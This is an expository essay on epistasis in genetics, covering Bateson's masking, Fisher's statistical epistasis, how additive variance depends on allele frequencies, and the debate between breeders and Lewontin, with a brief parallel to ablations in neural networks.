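# Epistasis and context-dependent gene effects as limits on additive explanation, in genetics and in neural networks

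## Genes, traits and the two meanings of epistasis

Epistasis means that one gene's effect depends on the other genes an organism carries. For example, a variant that turns a mouse's coat black may have no visible effect in a mouse that also carries a variant for grey. Epistasis limits the most common way of explaining a trait, which is to give each gene its own effect and add the effects up. Geneticists have argued for about a century over how much it limits such explanations. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same problem, because they also change one part of a system at a time and often assume that the separate results will sum.

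Geneticists disagree about epistasis partly because of the biology and partly because the word has two meanings. It can refer to how genes interact within an individual organism, or to the share of variation in a population that is attributed to gene interactions. That share can range from nearly zero to nearly all of the variation without any change in how the genes interact within the organism.

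### The additive model and the interaction term

A locus is a position in the genome, and an allele is one of the variants found there. A trait is any feature of an organism that can be measured or observed, such as height, coat colour or the presence of a disease. When a geneticist studies one locus, the rest of the genome is its genetic background. Humans, mice and peas are diploid, which means they carry two copies of each locus, one from each parent. If a locus has two possible alleles, a diploid organism can have three genotypes there. Haploid organisms, such as bacteria, carry one copy and can have only two. Haploids make simpler examples because in diploids the effects of the two copies at one locus may not be additive. Geneticists call this dominance and distinguish it from epistasis, which involves different loci.

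An additive model predicts a trait as a baseline plus a fixed contribution from each allele. For a haploid organism with two loci, let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the organism carries the variant at that locus and 0 if it carries the ordinary allele. The model is then

y = m + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂,

where m is the baseline and a₁ and a₂ are the two contributions. The attraction of such a model is economy. Twenty loci of this kind allow 2²⁰ genotypes, a little over a million, and an additive model describes all of them with 21 numbers.

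To find out whether two variants really do add, one needs four measurements: y₀₀ for an organism with neither variant, y₁₀ and y₀₁ for organisms with one each, and y₁₁ for an organism with both. The first variant alone changes the trait by y₁₀ − y₀₀ and the second alone by y₀₁ − y₀₀, while the two together change it by y₁₁ − y₀₀. The interaction term is the joint change minus the sum of the separate ones, which simplifies to

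y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀.

Suppose a plant with neither variant grows to 50 cm, a plant with only the first variant grows to 54 cm, and a plant with only the second grows to 56 cm. The separate effects are 4 cm and 6 cm, so an additive model predicts 60 cm for a plant with both. If that plant reaches 63 cm, the interaction term is 63 − 54 − 56 + 50 = 3 cm.

The interaction term also measures how much one variant's effect changes when the other is present. The first variant adds 4 cm in plants without the second and 63 − 56 = 7 cm in plants with it, so the difference is again 3 cm. Likewise, the second variant adds 6 cm on its own and 9 cm when the first is present. The extra 3 cm therefore cannot be attributed to either variant alone, and no further measurement on these four plants could divide it between them.

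### Bateson: one gene masks another

The word "epistasis" is older than this arithmetic. In the early 1900s, the English geneticist William Bateson and his colleague Reginald Punnett were crossing chickens with different combs. According to *The Language of Gene Interaction* (Phillips, 1998), one comb type, the "single", appeared too rarely for a trait that depends on one locus. Bateson and Punnett concluded that two loci determined comb type and that the single comb appeared only in birds with two recessive copies at both. When both parents have one dominant and one recessive copy at each locus, a quarter of a quarter of the chicks, or one in sixteen, inherit this combination.

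Bateson coined "epistasis", which translates as "standing upon", for cases where loci combine in unexpected ways, specifically where an allele at one locus hides the effect of an allele at another. The concept extended the idea of dominance, in which one allele hides the effect of its partner at the same locus. Phillips dates the term's first use to 1908 and its clearest statement to 1909.

In *Epistasis*, Cordell (2002) illustrates the idea with hair colour in mice. At one locus, allele B makes the hair black, and mice without it have white hair. But any copy of allele G at another locus makes the hair grey, whatever the mouse carries at the B locus. The B locus therefore affects hair colour only in mice without G, and in Bateson's terms G is epistatic to B.

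Masking makes the interaction term non-zero. In a simplified, haploid version of the mouse example, white scores 0 for darkness, grey 1 and black 2. A mouse with neither variant scores 0, one with only B scores 2, one with only G scores 1 and one with both scores 1, so the interaction term is 1 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −2. This is the effect of B with the sign reversed, because B has no effect when G is present. But many cases without masking also have a non-zero interaction term, including the plants above, where both variants stay visible in every combination.

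Cordell describes an in-between case, a disease that appears only in people who carry a predisposing allele at each of two loci. Without the allele at the second locus, the allele at the first has no visible effect, which looks like masking. But the reverse is also true, so each locus masks the other. Bateson's definition requires masking in one direction, but later geneticists called this symmetric case epistasis too. Bateson and Punnett had met the same arrangement in sweet peas. Two white-flowered plants, each of which would have bred true on its own, gave purple offspring when crossed, because each parent supplied one of two factors that the plant needs to make any colour. In the next generation, about nine plants in sixteen had coloured flowers, since three-quarters of them carried the first factor and three-quarters of those carried the second.

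### Fisher: what a linear fit leaves over

While Bateson was studying combs and petals, a rival school, the biometricians, was measuring traits such as human height, which vary continuously instead of falling into distinct classes. The two schools disagreed over whether Mendel's rules applied to such traits. The statistician Ronald Fisher ended the dispute in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918). He showed that many Mendelian loci, each with a small effect, would produce both the smooth distribution of heights and the resemblance between relatives that the biometricians had recorded.

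The paper also gave "variance" its statistical meaning, the average squared deviation from the mean. Fisher chose this measure because the variances of independent causes add, so one can calculate the percentage of the total that each cause contributes. For example, the correlation in height between brothers was about 0.54, so Fisher assigned 54% of the variance to ancestry and tried to explain the other 46%. Environment seemed too weak an explanation on the evidence then available. Fisher instead proposed the shuffling of alleles that makes children of the same parents differ.

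That programme requires a rule for what counts as a locus's contribution when effects do not simply add. Fisher's rule was to fit a line. The three genotypes at a single diploid locus may have any three trait values. Fisher replaced these with three evenly spaced values, chosen to minimise the sum of squared errors, with each genotype weighted by its frequency. The evenly spaced values are the additive part. When comparing relatives, the remainder behaves much like random measurement error.

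Two diploid loci give nine genotypes, and Fisher saw "no biological reason" why the nine trait values should be exact sums of single-locus values. The same procedure therefore applies. It finds the single-locus values that best fit the nine, and Fisher called what was left over "epistacy", which other geneticists soon changed back to Bateson's word, "epistasis". In one of Fisher's examples, male and female are treated as two Mendelian alternatives, so any locus that affects men and women to different extents is a case of epistacy. Fisher considered only pairs of loci, because even pairs introduced four unknown quantities, more than the data of the day could determine.

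Fisher's idea differs from Bateson's, and according to Cordell, Punnett pointed this out when he reviewed Fisher's paper. Bateson's epistasis is about what happens in an animal that carries G, whereas Fisher's measures how badly sums of gene effects fit a population, so it depends on which genotypes the population contains and in what numbers.

Geneticists now state Fisher's scheme through two quantities. One is the average effect of an allele, which Lee, Vattikuti and Chow (2015), in *Uncovering the Genetic Architectures of Quantitative Traits*, define as a weighted average. Swapping one allele for the other at a locus, while leaving the rest of the genome alone, may change the trait by different amounts in different genetic backgrounds. The average effect is the weighted average of these changes across all backgrounds, using Fisher's weights, which make it equal to the slope of the best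 linear fit. When the loci are statistically independent and haploid, each background is weighted by its frequency. The trait values are expectations over the environments in which the population currently lives, so an average effect is specific to one population in one range of conditions.

The additive variance is the variance among individuals in the sum of their alleles' average effects. Statistical epistasis is the genetic variance that remains after accounting for additive effects and dominance, and it comes from combinations of loci.

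In practice, nobody carries out the swaps. Lee and colleagues point out that the human genome has roughly ten million sites where both alleles are reasonably common. That allows three to the power of ten million genotypes, almost none of which any human has ever had. We can't list an allele's effect in every genetic background, but we can estimate its average effect from a sample of real people. The average is also the useful quantity for breeders, because additive variance determines how closely offspring resemble their parents and how fast a population responds to selection in the short term. Phillips grants these advantages but adds that averaging can hide how the genes actually interact, and that chance differences in allele frequency can change the result.

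Phillips credits James Cheverud and Eric Routman with introducing the terms "physiological" epistasis, for Bateson's side of the distinction, and "statistical" epistasis in 1995. Others prefer "functional" to "physiological", and *Estimation of Genetic Effects and Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (Le Rouzic and Álvarez-Castro, 2008) treats the two words as equivalent. Functional epistasis is the dependence of an allele's effect in an individual on the alleles that the individual carries at other loci. It is broader than masking, since the plants with 3 cm to spare show it too. In Le Rouzic and Álvarez-Castro's account, functional and statistical effects differ in their reference, the state from which they are measured. Functional effects are measured from a particular genotype and do not depend on genotype frequencies, while statistical effects are measured from the population mean and change whenever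 those frequencies do.

### One mechanism in different populations

The smallest example that separates the two meanings is a haploid version of the sweet peas. Two loci each have a variant, and the trait is 1 if the organism carries both variants and 0 otherwise. The interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Now suppose each variant has frequency p in the population and the two loci are independent, so that carrying one variant doesn't change the chance of carrying the other. We can then calculate how much of the genetic variance is additive.

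Start with the total. An organism has both variants with probability p × p = p², so the mean of the trait is p². A quantity that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance q(1 − q). Here q is p², and the total genetic variance is

p²(1 − p²) = p²(1 − p)(1 + p).

Adding the first variant raises the trait from 0 to 1 in an organism that already carries the second variant, and does nothing in an organism that doesn't. These two backgrounds occur with frequencies p and 1 − p, so the first variant's average effect is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. By symmetry, the second variant has the same average effect.

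The presence or absence of the first variant has variance p(1 − p), by the same rule as before. Each copy raises the trait by p units on average, and multiplying a variable by p multiplies its variance by p², so the first locus contributes p² × p(1 − p) = p³(1 − p). The second locus contributes the same amount. Because the loci are independent, their contributions add, and the additive variance is 2p³(1 − p).

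Dividing the additive variance by the total gives

2p³(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p)(1 + p)] = 2p / (1 + p).

The remainder, p²(1 − p)², is statistical epistasis. (Haploids have no dominance to subtract.)

| Frequency of each variant, p | Total genetic variance | Additive variance | Statistical epistasis | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 67% |
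| 0.9 | 0.1539 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 95% |

The organism works the same way in every row, but an additive model would explain 95% of the genetic variance in a population sampled at p = 0.9 and less than a fifth in one sampled at p = 0.1.

The fitted values show where the percentages come from. The best additive fit predicts −p² for an organism with neither variant, p − p² for an organism with one, and 2p − p² for an organism with both. At p = 0.9 those predictions are −0.81, 0.09 and 0.99. The true value for an organism with neither variant is 0, but only one organism in a hundred lacks both, so this mistake adds little to the total error. Most organisms carry both variants and most of the rest lack just one, and over that range the trait behaves as though each missing variant subtracted about one unit. At p = 0.1 the predictions are −0.01, 0.09 and 0.19. The fit is close for everyone except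 the one organism in a hundred that carries both variants, where it falls short by 0.81. Only that organism has the trait, so it accounts for nearly all the variance, and the additive fit explains little of it.

This second result conflicts with a common rule of thumb, given in the simulation study *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, that more of the non-additive effects turn into additive variance as allele frequencies approach 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues reason similarly that when an allele is rare, some genotypes are so scarce that they barely affect a linear fit. When a trait needs two variants, the rule holds near 1 but fails when both are rare, because each variant then almost never occurs with the other and its average effect shrinks towards zero. The effect of a variant's rarity therefore depends on how common the other variant is. If one has frequency 0.1 and the other 0.9,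 the additive share is 90%, because the rare variant nearly always occurs with the one it needs.

An individual-level measure gives a very different figure for the same organisms. *Survival of the Curviest*, a paper on how epistasis evolves, sets the additive share of a population's variance beside a measure that starts from one reference genotype. One adds up the effects of the single changes and divides by the effect of making them together. With an organism that has neither variant as the reference, each single change does nothing and the two together produce the trait, so the additive share is 0/1, or 0%, whatever p is. (Another reference would give another number.)

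Statistical epistasis can vanish even when genes still interact. When p reaches 1, every organism has both variants, so the trait is 1 throughout and has no variance, but losing either variant would still abolish it. Moore (2005), in *A global view of epistasis*, makes the general point that if every individual in a sample has the same DNA at the relevant loci, genes can interact in each of them without the interaction being statistically detectable.

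More elaborate populations show the same gap between functional epistasis and epistatic variance. In the simulations of *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, functional epistasis generated almost 50% of the variation in total genetic value, but epistatic variance made up only 5% of the genetic variance. The rest of the variation from functional epistasis was counted as additive variance. *Genomic selection strategies and their potential to maintain rare alleles* also describes functional interactions contributing to the additive and dominance components of the variance as well as the epistatic one.

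A large additive variance is poor evidence that genes act additively. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, explain that the fit first assigns as much variance as possible to the additive part, and only the remainder is called "epistatic". They also quote a standard textbook's warning that additive variance does not imply additive gene action. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, report that most genetic variance is additive. Their claim is about populations, and it can be true even when the genes interact heavily in every individual. Sackton and Hartl (2016), in *Genotypic Context and Epistasis in Individuals and Populations*, call the effects of genetic context at these two levels "sometimes contradictory". In 1918,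 on the same page where he introduced variance, Fisher warned against loose talk of a "percentage of causation" because it blurs the difference between the individual and the population.

### Components and activations in a neural network

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers it produces for a given input are called activations. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, a row of weights or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on some other input. Steering adds a chosen vector, called a steering vector, to the activations to push the network's behavior in a particular direction. For two ablations, y₀₀ is the output of the intact network,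 y₁₀ and y₀₁ are the outputs with one component removed, and y₁₁ is the output with both removed. The effects of the two removals are additive only if y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀ = 0.

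## The case that additive models are good enough

Animal and plant breeders have mostly treated epistasis as noise, and their predictions have not suffered. Crow (2010), in *On epistasis*, set out to explain why, drawing on Fisher. Hill, Goddard and Visscher had gathered much of the evidence for this explanation two years earlier. All of them accept that genes interact, but they hold that a sum of average effects still predicts most of what a breeder wants to know about a population.

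### Parents pass on alleles, not combinations

A calf receives one allele at each locus from its father and one from its mother. If the father was large because some of its alleles happened to work well together, many of those combinations break up in the next generation. The alleles survive, and each contributes its average effect across the new backgrounds. According to Fenster, Chao and Galloway (1997), Fisher thought that species mate more or less at random, so that selection acts on each allele in every background and the allele's average effect determines whether it spreads or disappears.

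Breeders put this to work in the breeder's equation,

R = h²S.

S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population average, and R is the amount by which their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the additive variance divided by the total variance of the trait. For the market weight of beef cattle, Hill and colleagues give an average heritability of 0.41. Suppose a herd averages 500 kg and the breeder mates only animals that average 550 kg. Then S is 50 kg, R is 0.41 × 50 = 20.5 kg, and the calves should grow to about 520 kg. The other 59% of the variance comes from the environment, dominance and epistasis, and the forecast doesn't depend on how much each contributes.

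Hansen (2013), in *Why Epistasis Is Important for Selection and Adaptation*, recounts a 1960 analysis by the geneticist Griffing, in which a quarter of the variance from pairwise interactions passes from parent to offspring. Selection on that variance makes well-matched alleles occur together more often than they would by chance. Recombination, the reshuffling of alleles between generations, then separates them, halving the excess every generation for loci on different chromosomes, so the gain fades once selection stops. Crow concludes that a population under steady selection soon changes at the rate given by its additive variance, and that adding epistatic terms to the formula is likely to make the forecast worse. This depends on recombination separating alleles fast enough. Neher and Shraiman (2009), in *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition*, describe a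 switch from selection on alleles to selection on whole genotypes when epistasis is strong relative to recombination.

Crow's longest-running example is maize in Illinois, where breeders have selected for high and low oil content for more than 100 generations. The two strains now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and selection for high oil still works. In an earlier paper, *Maintaining evolvability* (2008), Crow suggested that the additive variance doesn't run out because some favourable alleles become nearly universal and contribute less variance, while others that started out rare become common and contribute more. Hill and colleagues also cite a cross between high-oil and low-oil maize in which researchers found many additive loci and almost no epistasis. But similar crosses in chickens and mice showed strong epistasis for body weight, and Hill and colleagues say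 they do not understand why the results differ.

### Genomic selection

Genomic selection applies the same reasoning to DNA. Breeders measure a trait in a set of animals or plants, read their DNA at many marker sites, and estimate an effect for each marker. They can then score a candidate by summing the effects of its markers, even if they haven't measured the trait in that candidate. This is useful for dairy bulls, which give no milk themselves and are valued for their daughters. Animal breeders were already using a related statistical method in 1970 to predict the merit of about 1,200 Holstein bulls (Bernardo, 2020, *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding*). Crop breeders now use marker-based predictions routinely.

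That record shows that sums of marker effects can rank candidates well enough to be worth paying for. It is weak evidence that genes act additively, because a marker's estimated effect is an average across genetic backgrounds, and breeders estimate these effects in relatives of the candidates, whose backgrounds are similar.

Even for breeders, the additive part of genetic value is not always what matters. Farmers grow a wheat variety itself, not its offspring from random matings, so a wheat breeder wants the plant's whole genetic value, including interactions. Bernardo argues that plant breeders should retire the concept of additive variance.

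### Small effects have smaller products

Crow also expected additivity because traits such as height or yield depend on many loci with small effects. A Taylor series approximates a smooth function near a point by adding up terms for each small change, then terms for products of changes, and so on. When the changes are small, the products, which represent interactions between loci, are much smaller.

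Suppose each of two alleles makes a plant 1% taller, and their effects multiply. A plant with both is 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 times the original height, while an additive model predicts 1.02. The difference of 0.0001 is the interaction term, and it is a hundredth of either allele's effect. If each allele instead doubled the height, a plant with both would be four times as tall, an additive model would predict three times, and the interaction would be as large as either allele's effect.

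There are many more pairs of loci than loci, so tiny interactions could still add up. A hundred of these 1% alleles make a plant 2.70 times as tall, whereas adding their effects predicts a plant twice as tall. But hardly any real population contains both plants with none of the alleles and plants with all hundred. If the plants are haploid and each allele has a frequency of one half, nearly three-quarters of them carry between 45 and 55. Over that range, height rises from 1.565 to 1.729 times the original, and a straight line between those two values differs from the actual height at 50 alleles by 0.002, about 1% of the rise.

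Crow agrees that genes with large effects usually interact, but says developmental biologists may have a biased sample because large effects are the easiest to find. The argument also assumes a smooth relation between genes and trait, which does not hold when one gene masks another. In *Contribution of gene-gene interaction to genetic variation and its utilisation by selection*, Mäki-Tanila and Hill covered some cases that fit the argument less well, including traits that appear only when an underlying additive score passes a threshold. They still expected rather little epistatic variance.

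### How much variance is additive, and why

Direct estimates of epistatic variance are scarce. Half-siblings, for instance, share only a sixteenth of the variance due to pairwise additive interactions, so researchers can barely distinguish it from additive variance. Hill and colleagues therefore relied largely on indirect evidence. In laboratory animals, average heritabilities ranged from 0.26 for life-history traits to 0.46 for body form. A heritability near one half leaves at most the other half for dominance, epistasis and the environment together. In fruit flies, the number of bristles on one segment of the abdomen predicts the number on another only slightly better than the heritability would, which implies that about 80% of the genetic variance is additive.

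Hill and colleagues also collected twin correlations for 86 human traits from one Australian laboratory. Identical twins share every combination of alleles. Fraternal twins share half of the additive variance but no more than a quarter of the variance from dominance or interactions. Strong interactions should therefore make identical twins more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. The average correlations were 0.58 and 0.29, a ratio of two. A shared upbringing would lower the ratio and could hide some interaction, but they thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel so closely across so many traits. From all this evidence, they concluded that additive variance is usually more than half of the genetic variance and often close to all of it.

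Genes might interact very little. Hill and colleagues pursued another explanation, that interactions produce additive variance at the allele frequencies found in nature. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* (Hivert, Wray and Visscher, 2021) gives formulas for this. Take two diploid loci, A and B, whose alleles matter only in combination. An individual scores +1 if it is A₁A₁B₁B₁ or A₂A₂B₂B₂, −1 if it is A₁A₁B₂B₂ or A₂A₂B₁B₁, and 0 if it has two different alleles at either locus. If B₁ has frequency q, the average effect of A₁ is 2q − 1. The additive variance from a locus is the square of its average effect times its heterozygosity H, the share of individuals with two different alleles there. The interaction variance is the product of the two heterozygosities.

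When all the alleles have frequency one half, the average effects and the additive variance are both zero. The interaction variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so all of the genetic variance is epistatic. If A₁ and B₁ instead have frequency 0.1, each heterozygosity is 0.18 and each average effect is −0.8, so the additive variance is 2 × 0.18 × 0.64 = 0.230 and the interaction variance is 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032. The additive share of the genetic variance rises from zero to 88% because most individuals now carry two copies of B₂, and A₁ nearly always lowers the trait on that background.

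Nobody knows the allele frequencies at most loci behind complex traits, so Hill and colleagues calculated the expected additive share under different assumptions about them. Setting every frequency to one half describes a cross between two inbred lines. A uniform spread of frequencies roughly describes very old neutral alleles. Their main case was a U-shaped distribution, with density at frequency p proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], in which most loci have one rare allele. This distribution arises when mutation supplies new alleles and chance alone changes their frequencies.

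| Gene action | All frequencies ½ | Uniform | U-shaped (population of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One locus, complete dominance | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Two loci, effects only in combination (as above) | 0% | 67% | 92% |
| Two loci, a dominant allele at both needed (sweet peas) | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| Two loci, a dominant allele at either is enough | 27% | 56% | 75% |
| 100 loci, a dominant allele at any one is enough | 0% | 0% | 0% |

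The U-shaped column includes cases like the earlier haploid example with two rare variants, where the additive share was only 18%. Such cases add little to the total, because the frequencies that make the additive share small also tend to make the genetic variance small. In that example, the variance at frequency 0.1 was about a fifteenth of the variance at 0.9. Hill and colleagues also examined three pairs of loci that other researchers had published as striking cases of epistasis. The additive shares were 5%, 11% and 0% with all frequencies at one half, and 78%, 85% and 42% under the U-shaped distribution.

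The last row of the table is an exception. If any one of 100 loci is enough to produce the trait, almost everyone has the same trait value and an additive fit explains nothing. Hill and colleagues reply that such a model can't account for the resemblance between siblings or the steady decline of traits with inbreeding. In *Influence of Gene Interaction on Complex Trait Variation with Multilocus Models*, Mäki-Tanila and Hill (2014) found that in the models they studied, non-additive variance shrinks towards zero as loci are added, if allele frequencies are spread out.

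The calculation also assumes that an allele's frequency is unrelated to its effect, but selection makes the two related. For harmful recessive mutations, the expected additive share fell to 44%, although these mutations also contributed the least variance of any type that Hill and colleagues modelled. Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013) go further in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*. They argue that selection uses up additive variance, so most of the genetic variance that persists under selection should be non-additive. Litter size in pigs, a trait closely tied to fitness, is evidence against this conclusion, since most of its genetic variance appears to be additive.

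A direct test would compare populations with different allele frequencies. Such a comparison is possible in maize because researchers have studied both open-pollinated fields and crosses between inbred lines. Leaving epistasis aside, the additive share averaged 57% in the fields and 50% in the crosses. The difference is in the expected direction, but Hill and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Near-additive gene action therefore remains a possible explanation alongside allele frequencies.

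### What the view claims

The claim that additive models are good enough is about prediction and selection within one population. Hivert and colleagues call it a misconception that an additive model assumes no interaction. The average effect of A₁ above came entirely from its interaction with the B locus, and an additive model would estimate it correctly. Hivert and colleagues also warn against applying results from laboratory crosses to humans, because crosses set allele frequencies near one half, where interactions contribute the most variance.

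Hill and colleagues acknowledge that, if the interactions are real, an association found in one population may not show up in another with different allele frequencies. Crow concedes that interactions are essential to understanding how particular genes work.

### When selection shifts the frequencies

Selection changes allele frequencies, so it also changes average effects. Hansen argues that the classical case goes wrong here. If an allele becomes common at one locus, the genetic background changes for every locus that interacts with it, and so do those loci's contributions to the additive variance. These changes last, unlike the short-lived combinations in Griffing's analysis. Griffing excluded such lasting changes by assuming that additive variance stays constant.

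The accuracy of an additive model depends on whether the interactions tend to go in one direction. Carter, Hermisson and Hansen (2005), in *The role of epistatic gene interactions in the response to selection*, measured this with a number, ε, which is positive when alleles that raise a trait tend to strengthen each other. If the additive model predicts a response of R in one generation, epistasis adds about ½εR² to it and increases the additive variance by a fraction of about 2εR. With R = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the extra response is 2.5% of R, too little to notice. The additive variance grows by 10% in that generation, and the growth compounds, though other terms partly offset it. The plants whose alleles each raise height by 1% have positive ε. A straight line fitted around 50 alleles predicts a height of 2.46 for a plant with all hundred, well below the true 2.70. When ε is zero, though, Hansen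 accepts that a population can behave like an additive one for hundreds of generations.

Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, measured the effect in yellow monkeyflowers, *Mimulus guttatus*. They took seven stretches of genome that affect flower size and vary within one Oregon population, and bred them in pairs into a single inbred line. For 11 of the 21 pairs, they grew all nine genotypes and measured three flower dimensions and days to flowering. They then calculated the genetic variance for 200 randomly drawn sets of allele frequencies, once with the measured interactions and once with only the effects each locus had alone.

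Much of the result fits Hill and colleagues' account. Interactions were often as large as single-locus effects, yet under uniform frequencies 60% to 80% of the genetic variance was additive. But the interactions changed the amount of additive variance. For pistil length it averaged 0.14 with interactions and 0.08 without them, and for flower width 0.23 with and 0.29 without. For days to flowering it was 0.62 with and 0.11 without, though that comparison is doubtful because the estimated total genetic variance without interactions was only 0.01, less than the additive variance it should include. Some average effects also changed sign. A breeder could still use the additive variance of the current population, but could not calculate it from each locus's effect in one inbred line.

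Barton (2017) gives the best reply in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*. When enough loci affect a trait, selection on each of them is weaker than random drift, the chance fluctuation of allele frequencies. Selection then barely changes the genetic variance, whether or not the genes interact. Barton argues that even in the long run, epistasis may have only a modest effect on how far the trait moves. In the additive case, an allele at frequency p with a small advantage s takes over the population with probability of about p + 2p(1 − p)Nₑs, where Nₑ is the effective population size, which measures the strength of drift. Adding this up over all loci, Paixao and Barton (2016), in *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection*, put the total response at about 2Nₑ times the response in the first generation. With an Nₑ of 50, a first-generation response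 of 0.1 standard deviations would lead to a total of about 10 standard deviations.

Barton's reply works for traits spread over very many loci, but it doesn't apply to forecasts that depend on a few large ones. In *Influence of epistasis on response to genomic selection using complete sequence data*, Forneris, Vitezica and colleagues (2017) simulated genomic selection under strong epistasis using real fruit-fly sequences. Almost all of the response came from a few loci with large effects. Breeders have to keep re-estimating the average effects of such loci as allele frequencies change.

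## The case that a gene has an effect only in a context

Sewall Wright, Fisher's main opponent on how evolution works, thought that most genes occur in only a few genetic backgrounds, because populations are subdivided and few individuals move between them. Fenster and colleagues explain that selection can favour sets of alleles that work well together under these conditions. Richard Lewontin, Trudy Mackay, Hansen and Moore, later geneticists with quite different interests, share the premise that an allele has a definite effect only in an organism with particular other alleles, living in particular conditions. On their view, an average effect describes a population, not what an allele does in an organism, so a good additive fit is no evidence that the underlying causes combine additively.

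None of this contradicts the breeders' record. The disagreement is over what that record says about genes.

### Bricks and mortar

The classic statement of this case is Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, published in 1974 and reprinted in 2006. In 1969, the psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued from the high heritability of IQ scores that the average gap between black and white Americans must reflect genetic differences. Lewontin thought the error lay in the linear models behind Jensen's argument, which even geneticists who rejected such claims relied on.

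Lewontin begins by separating two questions about causes. The first is which of several alternative causes produced a result. For example, a doctor may ask whether a patient's disorder comes from two copies of one rare harmful allele or from many ordinary alleles combined with the environment, and evidence can in principle decide between them. The second is how much each cause contributed when several produced a result together, and several causes together produce every trait of every organism.

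Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man does all the mixing of mortar and his partner does all the laying, no comparison of mortar with bricks can tell us how much of the wall each man built. The interaction term also separates these cases. If the two bricklayers lay 300 and 200 bricks whether or not the other is there, they lay 500 together, and the interaction term is 500 − 300 − 200 + 0 = 0. If a mixer and a layer build a 500-brick wall together but would each have built nothing alone, the interaction term is the whole 500. The sweet peas are like the mixer and the layer, because they need two factors to make any colour.

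Geneticists get around the problem by changing the question. They ask how far an individual deviates from the population mean, and split the deviation:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e.

In the equation Y = μ + G + E + GE + e, Y is the individual's trait value and μ is the population mean. G is the deviation from μ of the average for everyone with the same genotype, and E is the same deviation for everyone in the same environment. GE is the part of the deviation for that combination of genotype and environment that G + E does not account for, and e is individual noise. The same algebra applies if G and E stand for two loci.

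The equation is true by definition, because GE and e absorb any discrepancy. All its terms are in units of the trait. A small genetic variance may mean that the genes barely affect the trait, or that they affect it strongly but everyone in the population carries the same alleles. Moore makes a similar point about interactions that no sample can reveal.

G, E and μ are averages over the population, so a different mix of genotypes or environments changes them. Lewontin therefore calls the analysis "local". Instead, he wanted the norm of reaction, a table that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment.

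The word "component" can also mislead, because removing a source of variation can increase the total. Lewontin makes this point in reply to Jensen and others, who described the genetic variance as the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment. The haploid sweet peas show how this happens with two loci. When each variant has frequency 0.1, the total variance is 0.0099. If a breeder gives every plant the second variant, the trait depends on the first locus alone, and its variance rises to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, about nine times the original. If the breeder instead gives every plant the ordinary allele at the second locus, no plant has the trait and the variance is zero. The original variance components are the same in both cases, so the breeder can't predict from them alone whether the variance will rise or fall.

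When effects add, these troubles disappear. The difference between two genotypes is then the same everywhere, and the makeup of the population doesn't matter. Lewontin suspects that people assume additivity so often because it is convenient in this way, and he attacks four reasons they give or might give for it. One is simplicity, but he sees no ground for expecting interactions to be small, and notes that they can dominate in systems near equilibrium. Another is a small interaction term in their own data, but a sample with a narrow range of genotypes and environments will usually understate the interaction over the full range. He also accuses Jensen of assuming near-additivity because it suited the conclusion.

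The remaining argument, which Crow would also use, relies on the Taylor series. Lewontin accepts the mathematics but says the approximation holds only near the point of expansion, here the population mean. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Crow was forecasting the next generations of a population that stays near its mean. A local approximation is enough for that, but not for predicting what happens to a plant with all hundred alleles for height.

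Lewontin allowed that variance components help predict the response to selection, as long as researchers separate the additive part from the non-additive part. Such predictions are useful in cattle breeding, but he thought they had little practical value in humans and urged colleagues to abandon "the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

The wall example also makes the choice look starker than it is, because most pairs of genes probably resemble neither two bricklayers nor a bricklayer and a mixer. In the plants that grew from 50 cm to 63 cm, the separate effects account for 10 of the 13 cm, and the other 3 cm depend on the combination. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects instead that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate an effect, which is a difference in the trait, from a measurable factor, such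 as a particular allele or a temperature. The examples therefore make it look easier than it is to get from differences among varieties to the factors behind them.

### Coding the same genes another way

Huang and Mackay show that dominance or epistasis can account for as much of the variance as additive effects usually do, simply by being fitted first in the model. This answers the usual defence of additive gene action, which is that additive variance is so large.

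In a hypothetical plant, each copy of an allele at one diploid locus adds exactly 2 cm of height. The standard method codes the three genotypes as 0, 1 and 2 and fits a line. Huang and Mackay's alternative codes them as 0, 2 and 2, as though one copy had the same effect as two. The results below assume that both alleles have a frequency of one half.

| Copies of the tall allele | Share of plants | True height | Fitted height, additive coding | Fitted height, dominance coding |
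|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 50% | 12 cm | 12 cm | 12.67 cm |
| 2 | 25% | 14 cm | 14 cm | 12.67 cm |

The dominance coding is wrong about the biology, yet it captures 67% of the genetic variance. In general it captures 2q/(1 + q) of the variance from a perfectly additive gene, where q is the frequency of the short allele, so at q = 0.9 it captures 95%. The same formula gives the additive share in the sweet peas, where a straight line approximated an all-or-nothing trait. Here the approximation runs the other way, but the share is the same because correlation is symmetric.

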